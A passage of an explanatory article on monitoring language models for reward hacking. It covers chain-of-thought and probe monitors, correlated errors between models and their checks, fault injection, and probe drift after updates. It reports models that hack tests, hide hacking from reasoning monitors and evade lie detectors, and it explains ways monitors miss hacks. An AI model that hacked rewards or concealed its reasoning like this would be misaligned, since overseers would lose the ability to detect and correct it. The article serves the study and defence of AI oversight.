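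If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, 1,000 hacks at the start would become 1,260 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would rise from 112 to about 459, while mentioned hacks would fall only from 888 to about 801. Someone reading the reasoning could still find most of the hacks, so the damage was more limited than in OpenAI's experiment. But someone tracking only the vocabulary would have thought hacking was declining when it was probably increasing.

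Google also examined a comparable run after hiding the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Without that comparison, another possible explanation would be that the model stopped discussing hacks because they had become routine.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these accidents make it harder to judge how current models behave, since misconduct may look unintentional if the model's written reasoning is misleading. If developers use text from such a model in the early training of the next one, the new model could also inherit the habit of concealment. The post notes that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning in its risk assessment, which reduces the immediate harm.

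Not all training has this effect. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes earlier findings as inconsistent, since some kinds of reinforcement learning made reasoning harder to monitor and others did not. One important factor is whether the reward depends on what the reasoning says or only on the result.

### A penalty based on a probe

Penalizing responses flagged by a probe can work better than the results for written reasoning suggest. In one experiment, researchers gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that tested its code. The model hardly ever used the loophole at first, but after ordinary training it did so on about 79% of the test problems. When the researchers penalized every response that a probe flagged as using the loophole, the final rate was 0% in all the training runs.

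The probe was right only about 80% of the time during this training, but a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time did worse, with an average hacking rate of 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect an early sign of hacking, so the penalty discourages the behaviour before it fully develops. If so, overall accuracy is a poor guide to a monitor's usefulness in training, because some apparent false alarms may flag responses that were heading towards a hack.

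Excluding flagged responses from training worked less well than penalizing them. Exclusion prevents the model from learning from a detected hack but gives it no reason to avoid one. One of the runs that used the probe this way ended in widespread hacking. In the runs where hacking became widespread, the monitors' accuracy also fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. That may be a sign of evasion, though there were too few such runs to be sure.

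These runs lasted only 200 training steps and involved one loophole the researchers already knew about. The penalty also began before the model had learned to hack. A model that already hacked regularly would produce many more hacks that the probe could miss, and any it missed would earn the full reward.

### Should developers train on internal signals at all?

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, an essay about OpenAI's results, Zvi Mowshowitz takes the strict position that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the technique they use to detect misbehaviour, because such training teaches the model to defeat the technique. Under this rule, a correctness probe can be a training signal or a monitor, but not both, and developers who keep it as a monitor must improve the model in a slower or more expensive way.

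When Goodfire proposed using interpretability to guide training, a participant in the discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* made the same objection. Another comment suggested that Goodfire's approach might differ, because it appeared to be separating each training update into components with recognizable meanings and choosing which to apply, rather than penalizing whatever a detector flags. The commenter did not know whether this difference would be enough to answer the objection.

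A further reply in *goodfire and training on interpretability* defended the general idea by comparing it to compassion. On this account, the human brain has an innate reward that depends partly on what a person is thinking about, so a reward connected to an AI system's internal states could help produce good motives too. This argument suggests that some such design might work, but it isn't evidence that today's probes would.

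Cundy and Gleave agree that training against a monitor generally seems unwise, but they expect companies to do something like it anyway because it saves money. Showing human reviewers a "deception alarm" also trains the model against the monitor, because the alarm influences the reviewers' judgements and the model learns from those judgements. A company that keeps the monitor out of its reward formula could therefore still break the strict rule by showing the alarm to its reviewers.

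Hidden states might withstand training pressure better than written reasoning. A model can leave out a sentence such as "let's hack" without changing its code, whereas its hidden states are part of the computation that produces the code. But the experiments on confidence directions showed that a model's internal verdict can also shift while its answer stays the same. The 0% hacking rate under the probe penalty and the 93% deception rate with a weak lie detector both involved signals from hidden states, so using hidden states doesn't determine the outcome by itself. The outcome also depends on how often the detector misses, how freely the model can search for those misses and how far it can move from its starting point.

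## When an answer and its check fail for the same reason

A developer can add a second monitor in the hope of catching what the first misses. How much this helps depends on how often the two fail on the same cases.

The probability that two units both fail is the probability that the first fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails when the first has. If their failures are independent, the first unit's failure doesn't change the probability that the second fails. Two units that each fail once in 100 uses then fail together once in 10,000 uses, and three such units fail together once in a million.

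This arithmetic doesn't hold for a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate parts fail together. Suppose a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause that always affects both. That cause alone makes both units fail once in 1,000 uses. Separate failures that happen to coincide raise the total to about 1.08 in 1,000, nearly eleven times the figure for independent units. Adding a third unit with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared cause still makes all three fail once in 1,000 uses.

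### Two copies of one circuit

Mitra and McCluskey list design mistakes, power-supply disturbances, radiation and electromagnetic interference among the causes of common-mode failures in hardware. They simulated pairs of faults in eight small circuits to test parity checks and two kinds of duplication. For each fault, they searched for the second fault that would hide the most errors, then averaged the share of wrong outputs that the check still detected.

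| Checking method | Wrong outputs detected, by circuit |
|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 0% in all eight |
| Two differently built copies | 30% to 70% |
| Parity | 6% to 53% |

Identical copies score zero because, for any fault in one copy, the worst second fault is the same fault in the same place in the other. Both copies then produce the same wrong output for every input, so the comparator finds a match.

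To build a different copy, the researchers flipped every output bit in the function's truth table, had a design program build a circuit for the flipped table, and added inverters at the end to restore the original outputs. In a simplified version of the earlier adder, both copies compute 5 + 6 = 1011, and the wire for the 4s digit sticks at 1 in both. If the copies are identical, both output 1111, or 15, and the comparator accepts the result. If one copy is flipped, it computes 0100 before its inverters, so its 4s wire should carry a 1 anyway and the fault has no effect. It outputs 1011 while the normal copy outputs 1111, and the comparator signals an error.

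The reversed copy can still fail in a matching way if its wire sticks at 0 instead. The differently built copies missed 30% to 70% of wrong outputs because the search for the worst second fault looked for matching failures like this one. They still did better than parity in every circuit, and they used from 4% less to 7% more chip area than identical copies.

These are worst-case figures. Identical copies still work well against random disturbances, as in IBM's duplicated processors, but they fail as a check when the same cause affects both copies.

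### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The units had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other ran as a backup.

Both units tried to convert a number called the horizontal bias into an integer, but it was too large for the integer format. Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail this way and had protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they believed these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against Ariane 5's trajectory. The software came almost unchanged from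 Ariane 4, and the function that failed had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

Each unit detected the error and shut down its processor, as the specification required. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware failure, since the backup is probably healthy, but this time the backup had already stopped for the same reason. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that the shutdown rule had switched off two healthy units, and it blamed a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised that the units would no longer shut down in response to a fault.

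### Programs written separately

The obvious remedy is to have different people write the primary and backup software. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority output. This provides the promised reliability only if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

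Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to determine from radar data whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

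Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which can give the wrong result when numbers have limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and other programmers checked for only one of these. The shared faults occurred at both universities, so being taught together doesn't explain them. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also made several of these mistakes. One explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people go wrong in the same places even when they work separately.

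The experiment used one small program. The researchers concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, but not that it never works.

### One set of weights

A language model and a probe on its hidden states are less independent than two programmers who never speak to each other, because the same weights produce both the answer and the information the probe reads. If the model has learned something false, the error can therefore corrupt both, as Lu's results on self-judgement suggest.

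Some errors affect the answer but not the check. Models usually choose words partly at random, so a model may write a wrong digit even though it gave that digit a low probability. Its hidden states can then still indicate the error, just as a second processor can expose a bit flip in the first. A false belief can affect both the answer and the check, more like the design error that shut down both the main and backup inertial reference systems on Ariane 501.

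Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated self-consistent errors from inconsistent ones. They took a model's preferred answer to each question, then sampled 15 more answers. They called an error self-consistent if the preferred answer was wrong and all 15 samples agreed with it. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

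The researchers then trained and tested probes on two sets of data with equal numbers of errors but different kinds of error. On science questions, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.79 for self-consistent ones. When the training questions came from a different dataset, the scores were 0.91 and 0.73. Measuring disagreement among sampled answers worked well for inconsistent errors (0.88) but was slightly worse than guessing for self-consistent ones (0.46), as expected when the samples all agree.

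An AUROC of 0.79 is well above chance, so the answer and the signal don't always fail together, even on errors that a model makes every time. For example, the hidden states may encode that a subject is unfamiliar without containing the right answer. But the probe is weakest on the errors that larger models still make.

### Checking with a second model

Tan, Sun and colleagues also gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of its score and the score from the probe on the first model. On science questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. When the training questions came from another dataset, it raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83.

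The improvement could come from using a different model or from using one with more knowledge. A comparison of four second models, each checking answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, helps separate these explanations. The Qwen model's own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors.

| Second model | Second model's probe alone | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 0.813 | 0.836 |
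| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The small Llama model's probe was slightly worse than the original model's own probe, but combining the two beat either one, so they must make different mistakes. Adding the small Qwen model's probe instead gave only about half the gain, and that model is more closely related to the one it was checking. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best weighting gave no weight to the original model's probe, so that gain came from using a better judge. The differences are small and come from one dataset, but they suggest that both explanations are partly right.

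A second model helps because it often doesn't share the first model's errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made self-consistent errors.

Other measurements seem much less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

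These results are compatible because the 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the 9.6% also includes questions that the second model got right. Suppose the first model makes 100 errors, the second is wrong on 40 of the same questions, and the two agree on 60% of those. If the second model judged answers by comparing them with its own, it would approve 24 of the 100 errors. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used models as judges. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it themselves.

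Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A simple version of the measure counts only whether each answer is right. Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so their expected agreement is 68%. If two models with that accuracy agree on 84% of questions, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

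Nine judge models gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across 130 models, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend has continued in newer models, a second model is a weaker check on the most capable systems, whose errors people have the most trouble finding themselves.

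### Nine judges with two votes

Adding more models has limited value if they share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence supported, contradicted or was neutral towards another. The standard was the majority opinion of 100 people. To express how much independent information the panel provided, Kohli used

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

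where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so no number of judges with this correlation could provide more than about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent errors. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single judge's was 71.8%. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. Some items are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them, so an "error" can be a defensible reading, but the effective number of votes was also about two on a task that compared pairs of responses.

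Other panels give similar results. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) amounted to 3.5 independent ones, and the 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks product data for online shops, amounted to 2.6.

Programs that models write also fail on the same tests. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the anti-missile experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times in a million, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that encloses them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is far larger than the smallest enclosing one. The mistake appeared in all three languages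 and with several agents.

Majority voting still helped. Across all possible groups of three programs, the average number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for single programs. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two better programs can outvote it. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The groups that failed did so on about 416 tests on average, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that voting removed isolated faults but not the shared one.

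*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of voting among programs across 224 problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the share was below 30%.

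### A probe and a text monitor together

Suppose a developer uses a probe and a text monitor to detect reward hacks, and investigates whenever either raises an alarm. The probe misses 10% of hacks and the text monitor misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 2% of hacks (0.10 × 0.20).

Now suppose that 5% of hacks defeat both monitors for one shared reason. For example, the model may regard an object that always compares as equal as a legitimate way to pass a test. Its hidden states then show no sign of cheating, and its written reasoning gives the text monitor nothing to flag. Of 1,000 hacks, 50 get past both monitors in this way. Among the other 950, the probe misses 50 and the text monitor misses 150. If those misses are independent, they overlap on 50 × 150 / 950, or about 8 hacks. In total, both monitors miss about 58 hacks, or 5.8%, nearly three times the 2% that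 the developer expected. (All the starting figures are invented.)

Improving the monitors on the other 950 hacks barely reduces the total number missed. If the probe missed 25 of those hacks instead of 50, the total would fall only from 58 to 54. A third monitor that relied on the same signs of cheating would also miss the 50 shared misses. One that caught half of those 50 would reduce the total by at least 25.

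The second monitor is still worth having, because the probe alone misses 100 hacks and adding the text monitor reduces this to 58. But it would be a mistake to report the 2% figure or to relax other safeguards because of it. A second monitor can also add false alarms if either one can trigger an investigation. If each wrongly flags 5% of honest responses, the pair wrongly flags between 5% and 10%, depending on how much the false alarms overlap.

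The evidence on models supports this qualified case for a second check. In experiments by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, a larger model trained on a smaller model's labels improved more when the two models' mistakes were less similar. The smaller model had already trained on the task and had learned some things that the larger one hadn't. After training on the smaller model's labels, the larger model was more accurate on average than either had been before.

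### What counts as different

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers identify causes that could disable several parts together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts differ. For a language model, a shared false belief is one such cause, and different training data is the most direct way to avoid it. Using a checker from another company doesn't help if both models learned the same misconception from the same web pages.

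Smaller differences between judges reduce shared errors less. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so switching to another family helps more than changing the prompt, but the judges still share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training data, so the size of that effect remains unclear. Models with different names can also make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

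A monitor can also use different evidence, such as a document in which it looks up a fact. For reward hacking, it can check a log of the files an agent changed rather than the agent's own account of its work. A probe and a text monitor use only partly different evidence, because the hidden states and the text come from the same model.

With an outside test of the result, no one has to judge an answer by how plausible it seems. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) describes a program that a model wrote to count the n-digit numbers that begin or end with 1. For numbers of two or more digits, it used the correct formula, 18 × 10^(n − 2), but four of seven judge models rejected the program. Running some of the available tests showed that it worked.

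Across 3,241 programs, the seven judges' majority verdict was right 82.4% of the time. When the vote was 4 to 3, Shu replaced one of the majority's votes with the result of running about a fifth of the tests. This raised accuracy to 85.6%, although only 16% of the programs had such a close vote. Using the test result alone gave 87.6%, so including the judges' votes made the verdict less accurate. The partial tests had an advantage because they came from the same test suite that defined which programs were correct. Their errors correlated with the judges' errors (0.31) about as much as the judges' errors correlated with one another (0.28). The gain shows that the tests were often right when the judges were almost evenly split, not that they were statistically independent of the judges.

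An outside test can still share a weakness with what it checks. If a coding agent can edit the tests, or if a model misreads the specification and then writes the tests itself, a wrong program can pass. In the Ariane 5 simulations of complete flights, software models replaced the two measuring units, so the faulty conversion never ran. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test of the real unit, using signals that simulated the predicted flight, would have exposed the fault.

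## How such a monitor could be tested before anyone relies on it

A monitor's misses leave no record, so a developer can't measure its catch rate by waiting for real reward hacks. Engineers solve the same problem for rare hardware faults with fault injection, which means planting known faults in a working system and counting how many its checks handle.

### Fault injection in hardware

Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, tested Delta-4, a network design meant to keep working when one of its computers fails. They connected four computers and planted faults in the circuit board that linked one of them to the rest. A tool forced up to three pins at a time to 0 or 1 while the computers exchanged messages. The researchers recorded whether each fault caused an error, whether the board detected the error and disconnected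 its computer, and whether the other computers kept communicating correctly. They ran almost 20,000 such experiments, each about five minutes long.

A planted fault tests a check only if it causes an error. Forcing a pin to 0 does nothing if the pin already carries 0, and in one typical series about 7% of the faults had no effect. In the tests of the best version, 4,019 faults caused errors, and the network tolerated all but 18 of them. Its coverage, here the share of these faults it tolerated, was 99.55%, with 95% confidence limits of 99.34% and 99.70%.

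Those limits put the share of faults that got through between 0.30% and 0.66%, so the upper figure is more than twice as high as the lower. Arlat and colleagues used the results to estimate how much longer the network would run than a single computer before failing. Under optimistic assumptions, their best estimate was 2,000 times as long, with limits of 800 and 4,000.

*Statistical Fault Injection* criticizes earlier articles for planting a random sample of faults without quantifying the resulting uncertainty. Measuring a monitor's catch rate to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, when that rate is near 90%, takes about 864 planted hacks (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02²). The hacks also have to be independent, because a hundred copies of one trick with different variable names provide little more evidence than a single copy.

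### When planted faults resemble real ones

*Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) examines when coverage measured in testing carries over to real use. To test for radiation faults, engineers can expose a computer to more intense radiation of the same kind, which makes the faults more frequent without changing their nature. Design mistakes are harder to test for, because planting bugs in a program shows how its checks handle those bugs, which may be unrelated to how they handle the bugs already there.

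Popov and Strigini also warn against averaging coverage with the wrong weights. In an invented example, 90% of a coding model's tasks are routine, and it hacks 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard, and it hacks 30% of those. A monitor catches 95% of the hacks on routine tasks and 50% of the hacks on hard ones. Weighting these rates by the number of tasks gives a catch rate of 90.5%. But 1,000 tasks contain 9 hacks on routine tasks and 30 on hard ones, and the monitor catches only about 24 of these 39, or 60%. A developer therefore has to weight each catch rate by how often that kind of hack occurs, which nobody knows before deployment.

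### Planting hacks and false beliefs in a model

Reward hacks and false beliefs come from training, so they are more like design mistakes than faults caused by radiation. For that reason, a monitor that catches planted hacks may still miss real ones, though one that misses planted hacks is probably not good enough.

A developer could plant hacks by giving a copy of the model programming tasks whose tests have known loopholes, and prompting or training it to exploit them. Hidden tests and a log of file changes would identify most of the hacks. The developer should compare hacked and honest answers from the same model, as Jiang and colleagues did. The result is the share of hacks the monitor catches for those loopholes in that copy.

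Planted hacks may be easier to detect than hacks a model discovers by itself. If a prompt tells the model to cheat, the instruction is in the hidden states too. Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agent" models, built as stand-ins for models that behave well only while monitored. It had trained them to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to misbehave on some kinds of question when it gave 2024. A probe may find a switch like that easily, but a model that learned to misbehave in ordinary training might not have one.

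Artificial examples don't always mislead, however. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that probes trained on synthetic text also worked well on varied real-world data. Those probes looked for conversations that might lead to significant harm. A reader can often recognize such conversations from the text, but a false belief may leave no sign there.

The developer could plant a false belief by training another copy on invented documents that say a bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1934. If the copy answers 1931 and the probe reads "right", the probe is following the model's belief. A reading of "wrong" is harder to interpret, because the copy may still have the true date from its original training and the probe may be detecting the conflict between the two dates. A model that has only ever learned the false date would not have this conflict.

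Next, the developer should train the probe on some types of error and test it on others. In their study of corrupted arithmetic, Goel and colleagues used answers that were one too high, ten times too large, in the wrong unit, the result of the wrong operation, or based on the wrong percentage. When they held out one type at a time, the probe detected wrong units and tenfold errors perfectly and the other types well. They also kept all versions of a problem together in either the training or the test data, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. These checks make it unlikely that the probe had memorized particular problems or one type of error. But all five types corrupt a stated result, so the test provides little evidence about whether the probe would detect an error such as ignoring a condition in the question.

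The test set also needs conflict cases like Lu's, both wrong answers that the model endorses and right answers that it rejects. These cases can't show how often such conflicts occur in normal use.

### Testing again after every round of training

The developer has to repeat all of these tests after each update, since the old probe may no longer fit. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four properties of prompts, such as whether a request is harmful, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of two open models. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing power, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of cases. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the updated models usually still contained the information,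 but in a different direction.

A steady AUROC doesn't show that a monitor still works as intended. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) took probes that detect harmful prompts and set their thresholds to flag about 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model without changing the probes or their thresholds. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every case, because the ranking of the prompts barely changed. In another case, the false-alarm rate fell by at least half, so the probe had become more lenient.

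Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine cases from the first phase of the study. This repair needs no new labels, so a developer can do it after every update. Measuring the catch rate still requires fresh examples of the behaviour the monitor is supposed to catch.

### A falling catch rate can look like good news

Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, 100 of which are hacks, and the monitor catches 90% of the hacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other answers. The next table compares this starting point with two possible outcomes of retraining. In the first, the catch rate drops to 50% and nobody notices. In the second, the monitor works as before and the model hacks less.

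| | Before retraining | Catch rate falls to 50% | Hacks fall to 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| Hacks caught | 90 | 50 | about 50 |
| False alarms | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| All alarms | 189 | 149 | 149 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 48% | 34% | 33% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are hacks | 0.10% | 0.51% | 0.06% |

Even before retraining, more than half the alarms are false. After retraining, a dashboard would show 149 alarms whether the monitor had deteriorated or the model had improved. Investigating every alarm wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, since about a third of the alarms are real in both. The cases differ in the unflagged answers, where hacks are about nine times as common if the monitor has deteriorated.

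The developer could check a random sample of unflagged answers. In a sample of 1,000, a careful reviewer would expect to find about five hacks if the catch rate had fallen, and probably none or one if it hadn't. Planting 100 known hacks would take less work and give a clearer result, with about 50 alarms if the catch rate had fallen and about 90 if it hadn't. That result would apply to real hacks only if retraining had affected them and the planted ones alike.

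### How developers validate probes in real use

The most detailed accounts of probes in commercial systems in 2026 come from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These probes are built to detect misuse, such as a user asking for help with an attack, not to track a model's verification of its own answers. Their results are therefore evidence about how to test probes, but not about self-verification signals.

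In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, chose thresholds on separate data, and tested the probes on inputs that differed from both. Because attacks are rare, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when choosing thresholds.

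Very long prompts, where the harmful request came with large amounts of ordinary code, broke the standard probes.

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, which weights some tokens more than others | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
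| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over a whole prompt can hide a short harmful request. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the average is above 0, and that the 10 consecutive tokens of a harmful request score 5 each while every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a 20-token prompt, which raises the alarm, but −0.94 in a 1,000-token prompt, which doesn't. The highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens is 5 in both prompts, so using that instead would catch the request each time. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

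Looking for the highest score can cause false alarms, because a long prompt gives a probe more chances to make a mistake. One design used only the highest-scoring tokens and caught every attack in the long prompts, but it also flagged 82% of the ordinary ones. The 10-token design the researchers chose still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those a language model had rewritten as stories. A reward hack can likewise be one line in a long coding session, so a probe for hacks would need to pass similar tests.

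*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested a probe on real traffic. The probe is part of a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For a month from 1 December 2025, the researchers ran the system as a shadow deployment, in which it scored real conversations without affecting the replies. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% for refusal. People also spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the system, in about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious vulnerability.

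A shadow deployment measures how often a monitor raises an alarm on real traffic, but it doesn't reveal what the monitor misses. Hired attackers can find misses, but only with the kinds of attack they think to try. They are also less useful for testing a self-verification monitor, because many of the errors it has to catch come from the model's training rather than a user's prompt.

### What an alarm should trigger

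A system can respond to an alarm by stopping the answer, sending it for review or using the alarm as a signal for retraining. Stopping the answer is the fastest response, but at the rates in the earlier example more than half of the stopped answers would be honest. The system also needs a rule for what to do after it stops an answer. Suppose a task is so hard that the model hacks it on 95% of attempts, and the monitor again catches 90% of hacks with 1% false alarms. With a single attempt, the user gets an undetected hack 9.5% of the time. If the system retries until the monitor raises no alarm, and the attempts are independent, the user gets an undetected hack 66% of the time, because retrying selects for answers that the monitor misses, even without retraining.

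Automatic corrections have had mixed results. In the arithmetic study, having the model redo the corrupted step helped little because it made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected. Generating several continuations and keeping the one the probe scored as least error-like worked better. On one Llama model, this corrected four answers and made none wrong. Those numbers are tiny, and the method also favors continuations with errors that the probe misses.

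Researchers at both companies favour review by a second model. Kramár and colleagues got fewer errors by sending about 8% of cases from the probe to a language model than by using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. At Anthropic, a probe alarm leads only to a second check, so the developers can set a low threshold that catches more attacks. Review doesn't change the model's weights, so the measured catch rate stays valid as long as the inputs stay similar and nobody trains on the reviewers' verdicts.

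Retraining is the most disputed response. Mowshowitz would rule it out because it teaches the model to defeat the monitor, but the experiment that penalized a Qwen model for responses flagged by a probe ended with no hacking. Even if retraining works, the old catch rate no longer applies, so the developer needs a new set of planted hacks to measure it again after each retraining.

Repairing the loophole that an alarm exposes is safer than penalizing the model, but it also makes the catch rate measured earlier less reliable. If developers repair only the loopholes that the monitor finds, the ones it misses make up a growing share of those that remain, so the catch rate can fall even if neither the model nor the probe has changed.
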